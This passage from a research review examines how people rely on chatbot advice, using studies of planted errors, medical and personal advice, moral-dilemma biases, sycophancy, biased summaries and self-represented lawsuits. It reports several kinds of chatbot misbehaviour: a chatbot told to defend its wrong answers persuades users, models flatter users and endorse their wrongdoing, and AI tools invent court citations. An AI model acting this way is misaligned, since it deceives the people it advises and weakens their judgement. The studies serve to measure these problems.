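Choosing the wrong fund lost participants less than 9 pence on average, given the index's average growth of 18% a round and the exchange rate of 400 units to the pound. Under the checking rule, the arithmetic would not be worth doing for most people with so little money at stake. People choosing a pension fund have far more reason to do it, but the experiment cannot show how many would.

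### How people behave when they miss an error

Final answers reveal that somebody missed an error but not what they were doing at the time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people recruited at two universities. Participants did three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

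- In a quiz, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word science article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered details, for example that sneezing flushes out "cells" where the article had "particulates".
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers prepared 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in the city.

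In the trip-planning task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and changed little afterwards. People who kept few errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the summary task, those who kept few errors also made small corrections to words and sentences, while those who kept many moved large blocks of text. Careful participants often read the task before turning to the chatbot, and some said they had their own rough outline in mind.

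In the quiz, the least careful participants went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. The more careful ones read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.

Nine people in the quiz paused, seemed to doubt the chatbot's answer and questioned the chatbot about it, but then accepted it anyway. They asked things like "But there is no air on the moon?" The researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors, and one participant wrote that it had "convinced me". These people had noticed that something might be wrong, which is the hard part of catching an error, but they checked with the chatbot that had made the error, although a search engine was available on the same screen.

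The habits are warning signs of over-reliance rather than causes of it. Pasting whole paragraphs carries over more of the planted errors, so the link between pasting and errors is partly a result of how the study was scored. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot, and the time limit made copying attractive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict over-reliance from a person's behaviour.

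### Personal advice in real life

When researchers plant errors, they know for certain which answers are wrong, but they also choose how common and how tempting the errors are. The results therefore show how likely people are to follow a wrong answer, but are little help in estimating how often they do so in daily use. If users follow 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, they over-rely in 8 of every 100 consultations when it is wrong 10% of the time, but in fewer than 2 when it is wrong 2% of the time. Ordinary errors may also be easier to notice than deliberately tempting ones, or harder if the user knows nothing about the subject.

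The small stakes in these experiments are a second reason the results may not match real decisions. A homeowner with £9,000 at risk may be more careful than someone who stands to gain 20 cents. The homeowner can also phone another builder, whereas Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. But someone who is worried or has no one else to ask may rely on a chatbot more than a laboratory volunteer does.

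A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, comes closer to real decisions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a personal problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies.

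People followed serious advice nearly as readily as trivial advice. An AI model rated each suggestion by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people reported following the advice even when these ratings were high, and the researchers found no reliable link between the stakes and whether people followed the advice. Among people with the most severe problems, 62% followed it. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

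The study did not assess whether each piece of advice was right for the person who received it, so we don't know how much of this reliance was over-reliance. Much of it was probably reasonable, since only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. The rates are also self-reported, and someone who tried one suggestion out of five may have said they followed the advice.

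The advice did not make people feel better in the long run. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so they may have been more motivated to begin with.

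Well-being is a crude measure of how good advice is, though. A suggestion that leads someone to a better job or an overdue medical test may not affect their mood within three weeks. The trial found no evidence that following a chatbot's advice on a personal problem does lasting good, but it could easily have missed practical benefits.

### When people fail to use right answers

Chatbots can also fail to help because people don't use the chatbots' correct advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and other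 doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Chatbot users were no better than people without a chatbot at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming relevant conditions.

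Some information was lost before the chatbot answered, because participants decided what to type, whereas the models working alone received the complete scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. Across all conversations, the three chatbots mentioned a relevant condition between 65.7% and 73.2% of the time, much less often than when they worked alone.

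A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of the conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their final answers. This under-reliance was not always due to stubbornness, because the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants had to pick out the correct ones and did hardly better than chance, with 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers being correct.

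Sometimes the chatbot's advice itself was wrong. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The study ran from August to October 2024, so current models may ask better questions and give more consistent answers. Better medical knowledge alone would not solve the problem, because the models already had far more of it than users managed to get out of them.

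Under-reliance was much rarer in the reasoning experiments, where the chatbot gave a single clear answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected only 7.3% of the right answers they asked for. Under-reliance was more common among the investors who needed help most. Among people who were better off choosing the fund with the higher final charge, 28.1% chose it without advice, and 74.4% chose it when the neutrally presented chatbot correctly recommended it. The other quarter still chose the worse fund, perhaps because a 9% charge looks so much worse than 3%.

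## Whether chatbot advice favours acting over waiting

People follow much of the advice chatbots give them, so a bias in that advice would affect many decisions. If chatbots tended to recommend action, people would send letters, sell shares and have operations when waiting would have been better. The evidence for such a bias is weaker than it may seem, partly because people easily confuse three different claims.

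### Three separate claims

Suppose the builder finishes the bathroom three weeks late. The homeowner talks to a chatbot about it and then sends a formal complaint. The chatbot could have contributed in any of these ways:

- **It recommends action too often.** It would have told most people in his position to complain, including many who should have let the matter drop. To show this, researchers need some cases where experts agree that waiting is best and others where they agree that acting is best. They can then count the chatbot's errors in each direction.
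- **It endorses whatever the user already favours.** He sounded angry, so it supported a complaint. If he had sounded reluctant, it would have supported letting the matter drop. To show this, researchers need to present the same facts with the user leaning each way and see whether the advice changes.
- **It makes acting cheaper.** It wrote the letter in a minute, and without it he would never have got round to writing one. To show this, researchers need to compare how often people act with and without a chatbot, whatever it recommends.

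Good advice often leads to action that turns out to be unnecessary, so judging whether a chatbot recommends action "too often" by counting those cases would mistake sound advice for action bias. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the new shower is leaking under the floor and will cause £3,000 of damage if nobody looks. Waiting then costs £300 on average, while a plumber's visit costs £100, so the homeowner should call the plumber even though nine visits in ten would find nothing.

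### Moral dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found the opposite of an action bias when they compared models with people on moral dilemmas. They gave four models and 285 people from a representative US sample 22 dilemmas, 13 of them moral, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The models had a stronger omission bias than people did, endorsing doing nothing more often even when acting might have helped more people.

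The other nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models gave more altruistic answers than people did, such as donating money or helping a competitor. Those are actions, so the models did not favour doing nothing on every kind of question.

The omission bias appeared again in a second experiment. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports 490 participants for that experiment, while Dolan reports 474. In a third experiment, which used everyday problems from a Reddit forum, such as whether to help a roommate, the models showed the bias but people did not.

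The fourth experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause. The version trained to be a chatbot had a strong omission bias, while the version without that training and one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Chatbot training therefore seems to have introduced the bias, at least in this model. None of the experiments tested whether the models' advice changed people's decisions.

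### How a tendency to answer "no" can flip the advice

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", whatever "no" meant. Suppose the homeowner discovers that his builder left dangerous wiring in a neighbour's house, and he wonders whether to report it. He could ask about this in two ways:

| Question | Answer from a model that favours inaction | Answer from a model that favours "no" |
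|---|---|---|
| "Should I report him?" | No, so he stays silent | No, so he stays silent |
| "Should I stay silent?" | Yes, so he stays silent | No, so he reports him |

The facts and options are the same in both rows, but a model that tends to answer "no" gives opposite advice. Only the second question distinguishes the two tendencies, because both lead to silence on the first. People probably name an action more often than an inaction when they ask "Should I…?", in which case the two tendencies would usually combine to favour waiting. The earlier version of the paper notes one exception, GPT-4o, which did not tend to answer "no".

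In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. A result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence that a model generally favours acting or waiting. Cheung and colleagues deliberately varied the wording, so their findings are less vulnerable to this problem.

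### Reversing what happens by default

A newer test, OMIT, checks whether models still favour inaction when doing nothing leads to the opposite result. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of each of 218 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering by the road, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the driver must decide whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the driver must decide whether to stop him.

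A model that consistently favours ending the deer's suffering should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, while one that favours sparing its life should do the reverse. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, since the model recommends inaction regardless of what happens to the deer, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

They tested 13 models, including these eight:

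| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

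Ten of the 13 models leaned towards inaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, recommended inaction in both versions of 39 dilemmas and action in both versions of only one. Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly leaned towards action. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 also leaned that way, but by only six dilemmas each, which could easily be chance. Most of these models therefore show omission bias even when the framing changes, but most also favoured the same outcome in both versions of most dilemmas.

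These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs of dilemmas. They had an AI model answer as a follower of each of five moral philosophies in turn, and kept the pairs on which its answers favoured opposite outcomes. The five models they added as a supplementary test showed omission bias at an average rate of 16.6% on the chosen dilemmas, but only 7.5% on a random sample of all the pairs.

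The test also cannot separate a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of omission bias of the 13 models, and it was also the exception to the "no" tendency in Cheung and colleagues' work. This is consistent with OMIT partly measuring a tendency to answer "no".

### Reasoning before answering

In OMIT's main test, the models had to answer "yes" or "no" without any explanation, which is unlike a normal conversation with a chatbot. Lee and colleagues then gave eight of the models other instructions, with these average results:

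| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% |
| Give a tentative answer, then argue against it | 40.4% | 5.3% |
| Give a tentative answer, then imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% |

When the models reasoned step by step, their average lean towards inaction disappeared. Gemma 3 27B went from leaning towards inaction (29.8% against 4.6%) to leaning towards action (3.7% against 23.4%). But asking the models for a tentative answer before they reasoned made the omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with "no" may then use its reasoning to justify that answer. Since many chatbots now reason before they reply, tests that require an immediate answer may overstate omission bias in everyday use.

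Advice on well-known dilemmas also depends heavily on the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes 1,000 requests for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever makes a runaway trolley kill one person instead of five. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, compared with 99.2% for o1-mini, a model that reasons before answering. In another dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge. GPT-4o never advised pushing him, but o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time.

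GPT-4o also gave no clear "yes" or "no" to 26.1% of the trolley requests. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a homeowner a balanced list of considerations advises neither acting nor waiting. Tests that require a choice hide such answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, told the models to pick an option whenever they declined to answer.

### Everyday decisions where waiting is best

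There is little direct evidence on whether chatbots favour acting over waiting in everyday advice. Findings from moral dilemmas, such as those about injured deer, may not apply to everyday decisions. In a moral dilemma somebody usually suffers whichever option is chosen, whereas a homeowner who waits a week before complaining may lose nothing.

Medicine and investing would offer better tests, because experts in both fields can agree on the right answer before anyone asks the chatbot. Doctors sometimes recommend watchful waiting, which means monitoring a condition and treating it only if it gets worse. An investor with a long-term plan may do best to hold shares through a fall in the market.

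A test for action bias would need both cases where waiting is best and cases where treatment is best. If waiting were best in every case, a chatbot that chose at random would wrongly recommend treatment half the time and so appear to have an action bias. Adding cases where treatment is best would show that the same chatbot wrongly recommends waiting just as often. Doctors can supply the correct answers, as they did for the medical scenarios that Bean and colleagues used, in which the levels of care ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

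Chatbots have suggested bankruptcy too soon and advised rest for a bleed around the brain, but such examples do not show whether chatbots more often err towards acting or waiting.

### When the question assumes that the user will act

In Okumura's study of causal caution, models that had identified the weaknesses in business data when asked for academic scrutiny rarely did so when asked for practical advice. The details suggest a narrower explanation than a general tendency for chatbots to recommend action too often.

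Five of the six requests for practical advice were worded as if the company would go ahead, with phrases such as "I want to propose this at a management meeting". The models gave a specific reason to doubt the evidence in only one of 200 answers to these requests. The sixth request described another company's results and asked, "How should we judge this?", and the models gave such a reason in 34 of 40 answers. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and because only one request asked for a judgement, its topic may have mattered as much as its wording. But the difference suggests that the models left out reasons for doubt because the other requests were worded as if the decision had been made, and not simply because those requests were practical.

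Okumura followed each piece of practical advice with a request to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships". Depending on the model, between 73.3% and 100% of the revised answers then contained a specific reason for doubt. The models could evidently identify weaknesses that their first answers had left out.

Okumura scored whether an answer expressed doubt, not whether it recommended action, so an answer that proposed a small, cheap trial could still have scored badly. He also did not include managers who were inclined to reject the plan, so the study cannot show whether the models would have agreed with them too. It is better evidence that chatbots accept the direction a user has chosen than that they favour action in general. A homeowner who asks "how do I word my complaint?" may similarly get a good letter but no warning if complaining is a bad idea.

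The term "action bias" also appears in research on a different problem. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, studied models that act as judges by choosing the better of two answers. In their method, another model rewrites the worse answer to display a suspected bias, and the bias counts as real if the judge then makes more mistakes. They list an action bias for at least three small models, but define it differently each time:

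- For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it means favouring action even when inaction might be wiser. The example is a judge that preferred specific instructions to an answer that urged caution and professional guidance.
- For Mistral 7B, it means preferring detailed steps even when they may be dangerous.
- For Llama 3.1 8B, it means preferring an answer that solves the problem directly to one that requires the user to do something, which is almost the reverse.

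Developers use models as judges to help select training data, so a judge's preference for detailed steps could eventually affect chatbots' advice. Lai and colleagues did not test this, and their results do not show that chatbots push users to act.

### Agreement with what the user has already done

The evidence that chatbots side with the user is stronger. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 models endorsed users' behaviour 49% more often than people did. In a preprint of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured endorsement as the share of answers that explicitly approved of what the user had done, among those that took a clear position.

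On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models averaged about 86%, a gap of 47 percentage points. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, a gap of 51 points. The published figure of 49% appears to be the average of these two gaps, which would make it 49 percentage points.

The Reddit result is less striking than it looks. The researchers chose only posts where the writer was at fault, so a model that answered at random would have sided with the writer about half the time. The result shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but not that they would side with anyone who asked. A fairer test would have each party describe the same dispute, for example the homeowner complaining about the delay and the builder about late payment. A chatbot that told both they were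 right would be endorsing whoever was asking. The result for general advice does not have this weakness, although the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, who may be blunter than most people.

The researchers then tested how agreement affects people. More than 2,400 people took part in the published study. The preprint covers 1,604 of them, in two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and a chatbot's response to it, and then answered as if they were the person in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers assigned each person at random to an agreeable chatbot or a more critical one. The agreeable chatbot had these effects on ratings from 1 to 7, compared with the critical one:

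| | Imagined dispute | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | Up 2.04 points (62%) | Up 1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to make amends | Down 1.45 points (28%) | Down 0.49 points (10%) |

Making amends included apologising, putting things right and changing their own behaviour, so agreement discouraged action in this experiment. If a chatbot agrees with a user that he has done nothing wrong, he has no reason to apologise and the dispute stays unresolved. Agreement could also encourage someone else to send an angry letter. Whether sycophancy favours acting or waiting therefore depends on what the user already thinks.

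The agreeable chatbot's answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Participants still rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Stanford University reports that they also rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective, so they did not seem to notice the flattery. The answers seldom stated outright that users were right. When one user admitted pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model's answer was that his actions seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

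These experiments compared two chatbots, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from the agreeable chatbot hardening people's views and how much from the critical one softening them. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial ones did, but Anthropic found sycophancy in Claude's responses to only 9% of real requests for guidance. Anthropic used a different definition and newer models, so the two results are hard to compare.

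### Summaries that make people keener to buy

A chatbot can also influence a decision without recommending anything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), participants said whether they would buy a product, without spending any money, and were more likely to say yes after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Among 70 participants, 84% of responses to the summaries favoured buying, compared with 52% for the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The paper reports that people were 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 62%.

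The researchers chose summaries that had greatly changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four older models each summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews, and only 1.4% to 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably make people less keen to buy.

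Overall, three of the models in that version made reviews more positive about as often as they made them more negative. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, made them more negative in 23.8% of cases and more positive in 10.7%. The later version covers more models, which may behave differently. The experiment shows that a flattering summary can make people more likely to buy, but not that the average summary does. It also provides little evidence about agreement with the user, because the models summarised the reviews without knowing what the reader wanted to hear.

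### Making action cheaper

Chatbots could lead people to act more often even if their advice were perfectly balanced. They help with paperwork, which mostly favours acting because waiting requires none. Suppose the homeowner has a 30% chance of recovering £400 from the builder through a small claim, so the claim is worth £120 on average. If preparing it takes £150 worth of his time, he should drop it. If a chatbot drafts the documents and preparation takes only £30 worth of his time, he gains £90 on average by going ahead.

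Some of the extra claims would recover money that people were owed and had previously written off. But each claim also takes up the builder's and the court's time, which homeowners don't count when deciding whether to claim. An increase in action therefore doesn't by itself show that people act too much.

The clearest test would be to give a random half of people with a grievance access to a chatbot and count how many in each half pursued their grievance. Conversation records cannot replace such a test. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, but nobody knows how many would have written something similar themselves. The recent rise in lawsuits brought without a lawyer is more relevant, because a lawsuit is an action and leaves a public record.

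### Which claim each study bears on

None of the studies above measured whether chatbots make people act by lowering the cost. They bear on the other two claims as follows:

| Study | Recommends action too often | Endorses what the user favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | Evidence against, in moral dilemmas | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues | Evidence against for most models, but no average lean after step-by-step reasoning | Not tested |
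| Okumura | Indirect evidence for | Evidence for, when the question assumes a plan |
| Lai and colleagues | Not tested in advice to users | Not tested |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not tested | Evidence for, with agreement discouraging amends |
| Alessa and colleagues | Shows that positive wording can encourage buying, not that it is typical | Not tested |

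## What court records and lawsuits show

If chatbots make it easier to pursue a grievance, the number of people suing without a lawyer should rise, since they gain the most from help with paperwork. US federal courts publish detailed data on who sues and how cases end, so researchers can look for a change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented (pro se) litigant. The share was still 11.4% in the year to September 2023, but rose to 14.5% the next year and 16.8% the year after. There were 41,490 such cases in that last year, compared with an annual average of 23,210 up to 2022.

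Nearly all the growth came from people who chose to sue. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The difference matters because a plaintiff can choose not to pursue a claim, while a defendant has to respond to one.

Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case into two groups by how often people represented themselves before ChatGPT's release. The "simple" group includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and the "complex" group includes patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple group and barely changed in the complex one. In about 63% of the simple cases, the plaintiff could have used a standard court template, but none of the complex types had one. This is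 the pattern to expect if chatbots mainly help people write the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

A separate study, *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), covered about 2.8 million filings from 2008 to 2025. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% after it. Their share of civil rights cases rose from 28.2% to 35.6%, but fell by 3.7 percentage points in immigration cases and 2.3 points in Social Security cases. Both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement makes a mistake in the analysis less likely but is not independent evidence of the rise.

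The cases also have more docket entries than before, which are the court's records of each motion, reply, order and so on. Shah and Levy counted entries in the first 180 days of each case, in the 54 of 94 court districts with full data. For self-represented cases filed in the second quarter of 2025, total entries per court were 158% above the average before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from a rise in the number of cases, which by these figures was about 87% per court (2.58 / 1.38 = 1.87). Entries per case also rose by 23% where people had lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

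All of this concerns federal courts, which are hard to use without a lawyer. They hear claims under federal law and disputes between people from different states over more than $75,000. An American homeowner whose bathroom renovation is late would normally sue in a state court. State and local courts handle more than 90% of US civil cases and have simpler rules. Shah and Levy therefore expect a larger rise there, but they have not yet measured it.

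### Looking for AI writing in the complaints

Shah and Levy checked whether people were using AI by running 200 randomly selected complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share it flagged rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026.

That 18.0% is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. The sample also includes lawyers' complaints, and probably overrepresents them, because it came from a public archive that relies on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

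Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints, all from self-represented plaintiffs, covering civil rights and a broad category of other claims under federal statutes. He scored each on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that AI models overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored highly, so he measured how much the share of high-scoring complaints had risen since then. It rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote from scratch and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms.

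His method can't distinguish false alarms from other high-scoring complaints, so the flagged group includes some people who wrote every word themselves. Both methods also miss chatbot use that leaves no trace in the text. Someone who asks a chatbot "do I have a case?" and then writes the complaint himself has relied on it for the most important decision, whether to sue, but his complaint will look like his own work.

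### Why this does not prove that chatbots caused the rise

Everyone in the United States gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so researchers have no group without it for comparison. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, though they find the trend hard to explain unless AI played some part. Cohen-Sasson found no significant jump when ChatGPT came out, but the self-represented share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year and grew by about 3 points a year afterwards. That pattern fits a technology that spread gradually. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the state's highest annual total before ChatGPT, which makes a local cause unlikely.

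But other things changed nationwide too. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt, and to cuts in federal enforcement in 2025 that may have left people to bring their own cases over consumer and civil rights violations. According to the paper, Shah and Levy's data also show a 42% rise in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012, when the economy was weak and chatbots could not have been the cause.

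The economy and politics may have contributed to the recent growth, but neither explanation fits all of the data well. Debt mostly leads to people being sued, whereas the growth came from people suing, although people short of money may also sue an employer or a lender. Weaker federal enforcement could well have added plaintiffs in 2025, when filings rose most, but the self-represented share had already climbed by about three percentage points in the year to September 2024.

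Georgetown Law also distrusts AI detectors, partly because earlier research found that they wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. Pangram flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it rarely flags legal documents wrongly in general. It is weaker evidence for documents written by self-represented people, because lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints.

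Even a perfect detector of AI-written complaints would not show whether ChatGPT leads to more lawsuits. Someone who used it to write a complaint might otherwise have written one themselves, hired a lawyer or never sued, and only in the last case is the lawsuit an additional one.

Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that visible AI writing could explain at most about 28% of the growth in lawsuits filed by self-represented plaintiffs. These plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35% of the later filings were extra (2,271 / 6,423). Across both kinds of complaint, the share with high AI scores rose by 9.8 points. Dividing 9.8 by 35 gives the 28%, which assumes that none of those additional high-scoring complaints would otherwise have been filed. The estimate is crude because the complaints came from only two categories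 of case. The other 72% of the growth may be due to less visible uses of chatbots or to something else.

### How the AI-flagged complaints fared

Cohen-Sasson then compared flagged and unflagged complaints, using only those that people had written from scratch after ChatGPT's release:

| | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Plaintiff apparently filing for the first time | 79.4% | 70.2% |
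| Dismissed, among closed cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among closed cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work but did worse in court. More of them came from first-time plaintiffs, so a few frequent litigants suing more often cannot explain the whole pattern. "First-time" means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample, which began in 2018.

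Courts dismissed about 248 of the 406 closed cases in the flagged group, roughly 30 more than they would have at the unflagged rate. The win rates are far less certain, because they come from about three wins in 47 judgments in the flagged group and 28 in 333 in the unflagged group. They provide no evidence that AI helps people win, but a modest effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed in so few cases.

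Timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals. AI writing became more common throughout the period, so the flagged cases are newer on average. A case filed in mid-2025 could be counted as closed only if it ended within months, and cases that end that quickly are often dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that cases still open could distort his results.

Shah and Levy reduced this problem by including only cases that had had at least 180 days to run, and counting only what happened within those 180 days. They looked at all self-represented cases, whether or not the complaint seemed AI-written, and found these approximate results:

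| Outcome within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

They conclude that the quality of cases has not detectably changed. Georgetown Law interprets the same figures more favourably, noting that losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three. But it leaves out the rise in dismissals, which are also defeats. Losses and dismissals together fell from about 79% to 76%, a small improvement at best.

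The two studies are consistent. If about 14% of complaints are AI-written and courts dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. Even if the gap is real, the chatbot may not have made the complaints worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to use one, perhaps after a lawyer has turned them down.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations that his data cannot separate. Chatbots may be better at supplying citations than at stating the specific facts that make a claim plausible. Cheaper drafting may lead people to file weaker cases. Or a sycophantic chatbot may persuade people that a weak claim is strong.

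### Wider access or claims that should not exist

Shah and Levy's counts suggest that the extra lawsuits include both worthwhile claims and hopeless ones. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is very roughly two extra settlements for every five extra dismissals.

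Whether a case is settled or dismissed is not a reliable measure of the claim's merit. A company may settle a worthless claim for a small sum because its lawyers would cost more, and a judge may dismiss a sound claim because the plaintiff chose the wrong court or stopped answering letters. Cohen-Sasson suggests having people assess the merit of a sample of complaints, which would be a better test than the outcome. He also points out that being heard has some value even to people who lose.

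Wider access would help people who cannot afford a lawyer the most, but the evidence that they gained the most is weak. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked for a waiver of the court fee fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If those percentages apply to all the filings Cohen-Sasson counted, the number who asked for a waiver still rose by roughly 30%, because there were many more cases. So poorer plaintiffs probably filed more lawsuits, although better-off plaintiffs increased theirs by more.

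The extra work for the courts is easier to establish. The number of federal judges is nearly fixed, and current guidance bars them from using AI to draft opinions. Even so, self-represented cases take no longer to finish than before the pandemic. Georgetown Law objects to calling these litigants a burden and notes that companies also use AI to file debt-collection cases in bulk. A fair account of the extra work would include the work created by those companies and by the lawyers whose cases have also become busier.

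### Fabricated citations

Some of this extra work is searching for cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material invented by AI, mostly fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill.

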